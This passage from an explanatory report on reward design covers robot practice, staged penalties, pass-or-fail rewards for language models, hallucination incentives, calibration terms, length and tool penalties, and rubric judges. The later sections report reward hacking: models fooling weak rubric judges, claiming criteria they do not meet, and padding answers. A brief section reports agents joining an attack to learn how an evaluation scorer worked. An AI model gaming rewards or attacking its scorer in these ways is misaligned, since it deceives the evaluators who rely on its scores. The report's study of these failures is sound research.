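If the prediction had fallen only to 95, the value would have been −5. The network's predictions work much like the potential in Ng and colleagues' theorem, but the network learns them from past attempts, so no designer has to choose them. The system labels each movement as better or worse than a threshold, trains the model on all the labeled movements, and then gives the model the "better" label when running the robot.

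This would be useless if the robot never succeeded, so before it practices, the model trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by people operating many kinds of robot, and then on demonstrations of the particular task. If demonstrations led the courier to make each of its 20 choices correctly 90% of the time, about one run in eight would succeed, compared with one in 10¹² for random choices. Pretraining on demonstrations therefore replaces shaping as the way to get the robot to its first successes. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robot does little deliberate exploration, which they consider reasonable because imitation already gives it sensible actions. In some tasks an expert could also take over during an attempt, and the system treated every correction as a good action.

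The next table gives the results after practice. Changes in speed and failures are relative to the same model trained only on demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | Success rate | Change with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Above 90% | 50% more completed per hour |
| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Below 90% | More than twice as many per hour, about half the failures |
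| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Above 90% | More than twice as many per hour, about half the failures |
| Assemble and label boxes | 600 seconds | About 90% for folding and for labeling | Twice as many per hour |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | 97% | Mostly removed a specific mistake |

The last task used two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations. Two rounds of practice without corrections were also enough to improve speed with T-shirts and shorts. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

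These results are strong evidence that a competent robot can get better and faster with little more than success labels. They don't show that a robot could learn this way from scratch, and people still had to label the attempts and reset the scene between them. A trained model could do the labeling instead, but it might count an attempt with the wrong drawer as a success. Amin and colleagues report only success rates and completed tasks per hour, not damage or energy use. The people who gave the demonstrations probably handled objects gently, and the robot's model may have learned to do the same. A reward for only success and speed doesn't encourage the robot to stay gentle, although the training method keeps the model fairly close to its earlier behavior.

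### Learning the task first and the manners later

A designer who cares about energy or smooth motion can leave those terms out until the robot knows the task. Freitag and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behavior reward

The task reward can include shaping, while the behavior reward covers things like effort and jerky motion. In the first stage, w is 0. Once the task reward stops improving, the program gradually raises w to its final value. It stores the two rewards for each past step separately, so it can reuse old experience by rescoring it with the new w.

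Freitag and colleagues compared this two-stage curriculum with training the same learning algorithms on the full reward from the start. All the tasks were simulated.

| Tasks | Measure | Everything at once | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks, final w = 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot among obstacles, average over three values of w | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
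| Twelve standard control tasks, final w = 0.5 | Task reward | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| The same twelve tasks | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |

In the last row, agents that trained on the full reward from the start ended up with less of it than agents that ignored part of it at first. Both groups had the same final weights, so bad weights can't explain the difference. The early penalties probably discouraged the first group from trying the movements they needed to discover, so they settled for saving effort. Knox and colleagues had proposed starting with small penalties and raising them as the agent improves, and these experiments support that idea for effort and smoothness.

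The exact time of the switch mattered little once the first stage was long enough. In a smaller test, even an early switch did better than training on everything at once. Other teams also phase in penalties. Li and colleagues trained DoubleBee for 1,900 rounds without the energy penalty and 4,000 with it, and Singh and Makhabel quadrupled their walking robot's penalty for abrupt commands as training went on. But Freitag and colleagues cite a 2025 study of autonomous trucks, by Deepthi Pathare and colleagues, that added reward terms in three stages and found little benefit.

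A curriculum also can't make up for the wrong weights. With w at 0.75, success on the robot-arm tasks fell to nearly zero with either method. In some other tasks, the agents that learned the task first finished with a lower full reward than the others. Freitag and colleagues found that this happened mostly where agents could do well on the behavior terms without learning the task. In those cases, the function gives a robot that ignores its task a higher score than the designer intended, so the designer has to change the weights.

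The main gap in this evidence is that it doesn't account for damage. Freitag and colleagues left out a collision penalty because in their tests it mainly hindered exploration and didn't produce better robots in the end. Their mobile robot earned 10 points for reaching its goal and nothing if it collided or ran out of time, but a collision is worse for a client who has to pay for repairs. The natural next experiment is to add the collision penalty only in the second stage, when the robot can already reach its goal and has less need to explore.

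## Pass-or-fail scoring of language-model agents

Developers of language models also train them with goal indicators, mainly on problems whose answers a program can check. The model answers a math question or writes a patch for some software. The program then compares the answer with the correct one, or runs a set of tests:

reward = 1 if the answer matches or the tests pass, and 0 otherwise

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), almost all successful applications of reinforcement learning to reasoning use this kind of reward. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that some developers give a wrong answer −1 instead of 0. This doesn't change which answer is best, because the function still has only two values.

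### Why developers chose it

The main alternative to a pass-or-fail checker is a learned judge, which a model can exploit by finding answers the judge overrates. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) attributes the strong results in math and programming to reliable checkers that the model can't directly manipulate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, adds that checkers take little compute and always give the same result for the same answer. It describes them as hard to game when passing the check is the same as reaching the goal. That isn't always the case, because a program can pass every test and still contain a bug.

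The reward is also sparse. A common training method has the model write several answers to the same question, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If every answer scores 0, none is above average and the model learns nothing. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has only about an 8% chance of including a success. *What Broke & Why* attributes several stalled training runs to pass-or-fail rewards and recommends a graded reward wherever possible. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers no longer have to estimate what people want from noisy comparisons, but they have to find rare successes among a huge number of possible answers.

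### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model assigns probability p to its best answer being right. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, then answering has an expected score of p. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. Answering has an expected score of

p − L(1 − p)

which is positive only if p > L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the designer sets

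L = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The expected score for answering is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 at 60% confidence, so the model should abstain, and 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 at 90% confidence, so it should answer. The threshold t is the same kind of indifference point that Knox and colleagues calculated for self-driving cars.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pass-or-fail scoring helps explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

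The later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of two OpenAI models on 4,326 factual questions. The last three columns below show scores for the same answers under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
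|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's earlier, lower score was therefore due to abstaining, and probably not to knowing less.

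The same scoring can discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers differed. This lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so it would look worse on most leaderboards. With a penalty of 1 point for each error, the change raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question so that a model can adjust to the stakes. The four models they tested abstained more often when the penalty for errors was higher. But when the stated thresholds were equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering.

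These experiments concern the tests developers use to compare models, and only indirectly the rewards in training. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data and algorithms according to test scores, so the tests' incentives still affect the model. They also prove that learning to predict text can cause false statements even without this scoring. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only learned to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

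### Adding a term for confidence

Damani and colleagues tested a repair in training itself. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence scores 1, a wrong answer with full confidence scores −1, and a wrong answer with no confidence scores 0.

If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p, which gives p². A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it reports 0.6, but only 0.2 if it claims to be certain. Since p² rises with p, the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right.

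This depends on the penalty having a limit. A common alternative replaces the squared term with the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Under that rule, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0, so the model would do better by giving that instead.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

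| Questions | Measure | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | With the confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Same kind as in training | Calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other sets | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other sets | Calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

In a separate experiment with math problems, the term reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

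The pass-or-fail model was wrong 37% of the time on the first kind of question, and its calibration error was also 0.37, as expected of a model that claims near-certainty every time. Adding the confidence term removed most of this calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, the calibration error was still 0.21, which is too large for the stated confidence to be taken literally.

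This reward doesn't teach the model to abstain, because an honest answer never has a negative expected score. Instead, the user chooses how much confidence to require before accepting an answer. Someone looking up a trivia answer might accept a confidence of 0.3, while someone checking a drug dose could require 0.99.

### Penalties for length and tool calls

Accuracy isn't the only thing users care about. Long answers are slow and expensive, and an agent can waste money on searches it doesn't need. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the standard way to penalize length:

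reward = 1 − γ × length if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With γ = 0.0001, a right answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.8, and a right answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2. The second score is lower than that of a wrong answer, so the model does better to give up on any problem that needs that much reasoning.

Such penalties often lower accuracy, and *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that accuracy collapses if the penalty is too heavy. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model that writes code for graphics processors, reports that a related model trained with a length penalty stopped writing out its reasoning within ten training steps, and its reward collapsed. Similarly, the courier robot stayed in its dock because the penalty for each minute was too high.

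A fixed length limit may be easier to get right than a penalty that grows with length. In *DLER* (2025), NVIDIA cut answers off at a maximum length. This shortened the output by more than 70%, with higher accuracy than earlier shortening methods. NVIDIA attributes the earlier methods' accuracy losses to poor training settings. It changed several of those settings along with the penalty, so the result doesn't show how much the limit contributed.

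Tool calls, such as running a search or a calculation, need a penalty too. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to use chemistry software and rewarded it for making the necessary calls, with no penalty for extra ones. The model averaged 18.33 calls per question when only 3.15 were needed. Half of the calls were repeats, and in 97% of runs the model used up its allowance without giving an answer. When the reward also depended on the share of calls that were necessary, the average came within 0.1 of the number needed.

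That reward requires a list of the necessary calls, but a few extra calls to explore can be legitimate. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) therefore penalizes calls only beyond one and a half times the number in a reference solution, so a task that needs four calls has a budget of six. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools, much as early penalties for effort kept simulated robots from learning their tasks.

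A model can also make a sensible number of tool calls without using the results. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes research agents that earned high rewards for correct answers and properly formatted searches, even though their reasoning didn't depend on what the searches returned.

Temporary terms are another option. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2.5 to divide work among several copies of itself. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains, the reward was

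task result + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks

The weights on the two extra terms fell to zero during training, so that the final model couldn't gain by starting needless copies. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that working in parallel made the system up to 4.5 times faster. Moonshot hasn't published enough detail to show how much these terms helped.

### Rubrics

Many questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no single answer for a program to check. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A second language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and

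reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

This is a plain sum of factors, like the courier's composite, with a separate set of factors for every question.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with two different judges. Three stronger models then checked the criteria for which the trained model had newly gained credit. A credit counted as false only if all three rejected it.

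| Judge during training | False share of new credits, medicine | False share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the model's score on an independent medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, but of the same kinds. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, implied a claim without stating it, or merely contained text on roughly the right topic.

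A weak judge's scores keep rising during training, so they can't be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no other judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the three stronger models' scores.

A better judge can't make up for what a rubric omits. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges shown the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while judges not shown it preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain. The trained model's answers became more complete but also longer and less accurate,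 as one would expect when a utility function omits brevity and gives little weight to avoiding errors. Some criteria called for advice to see a doctor, and a model can meet these by adding the same sentence to every answer.

A model may also learn to persuade the judge. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation the question asked for. By step 600, the judge gave full marks to all eight answers for 41.2% of questions. For those questions, the rubric score couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones, which is the problem with pass-or-fail rewards that graded scores were supposed to solve. Requiring the judge to quote the text that meets each criterion makes empty claims easier to catch.

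### Agents that went after the scorer

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) suggests that agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face described earlier mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Many of these agents had impossible tasks.

On an impossible task, honest work and an honest report that the task can't be done both score 0, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Giving credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible would weaken the incentive to cheat, just as giving credit for "I don't know" makes guessing less attractive. The attack happened during an evaluation, so it isn't direct evidence of what agents learn from pass-or-fail training.

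### What carries over to robots

The same arithmetic of guessing applies to robots, with staying parked in place of "I don't know". For the client who tolerates one breakage in a thousand trips by the stairs, t is 0.999, which gives the damage weight of 91,400 calculated earlier. A robot that could estimate its chance of success, as the model of Damani and colleagues learned to do, could ask for help before setting out if the estimate was below t. Their experiments involved only text, so it remains unclear whether a robot could learn to do this equally well.

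The training results apply less well to robots, which can't practice on the same scale as language models. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions in their first experiment. If the courier made eight attempts at each of 20,000 deliveries, at ten minutes an attempt, it would need about three years. Taking the stairs would halve the time, but the courier would break something about 16,000 times. A wrong answer to a practice question wastes only computing time, so a developer can leave errors unpenalized during training and correct the resulting overconfidence later. A robot's failures take up real time and can break things, so its builder has reason to begin with demonstrations or a simulator, and to include damage in the score before the robot practices in a real building.

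Robots also lack an equivalent of the test suite, so a person or a learned judge often decides whether the robot succeeded. The rubric experiments are probably a better guide to how such a judge will fail than the math and programming results.
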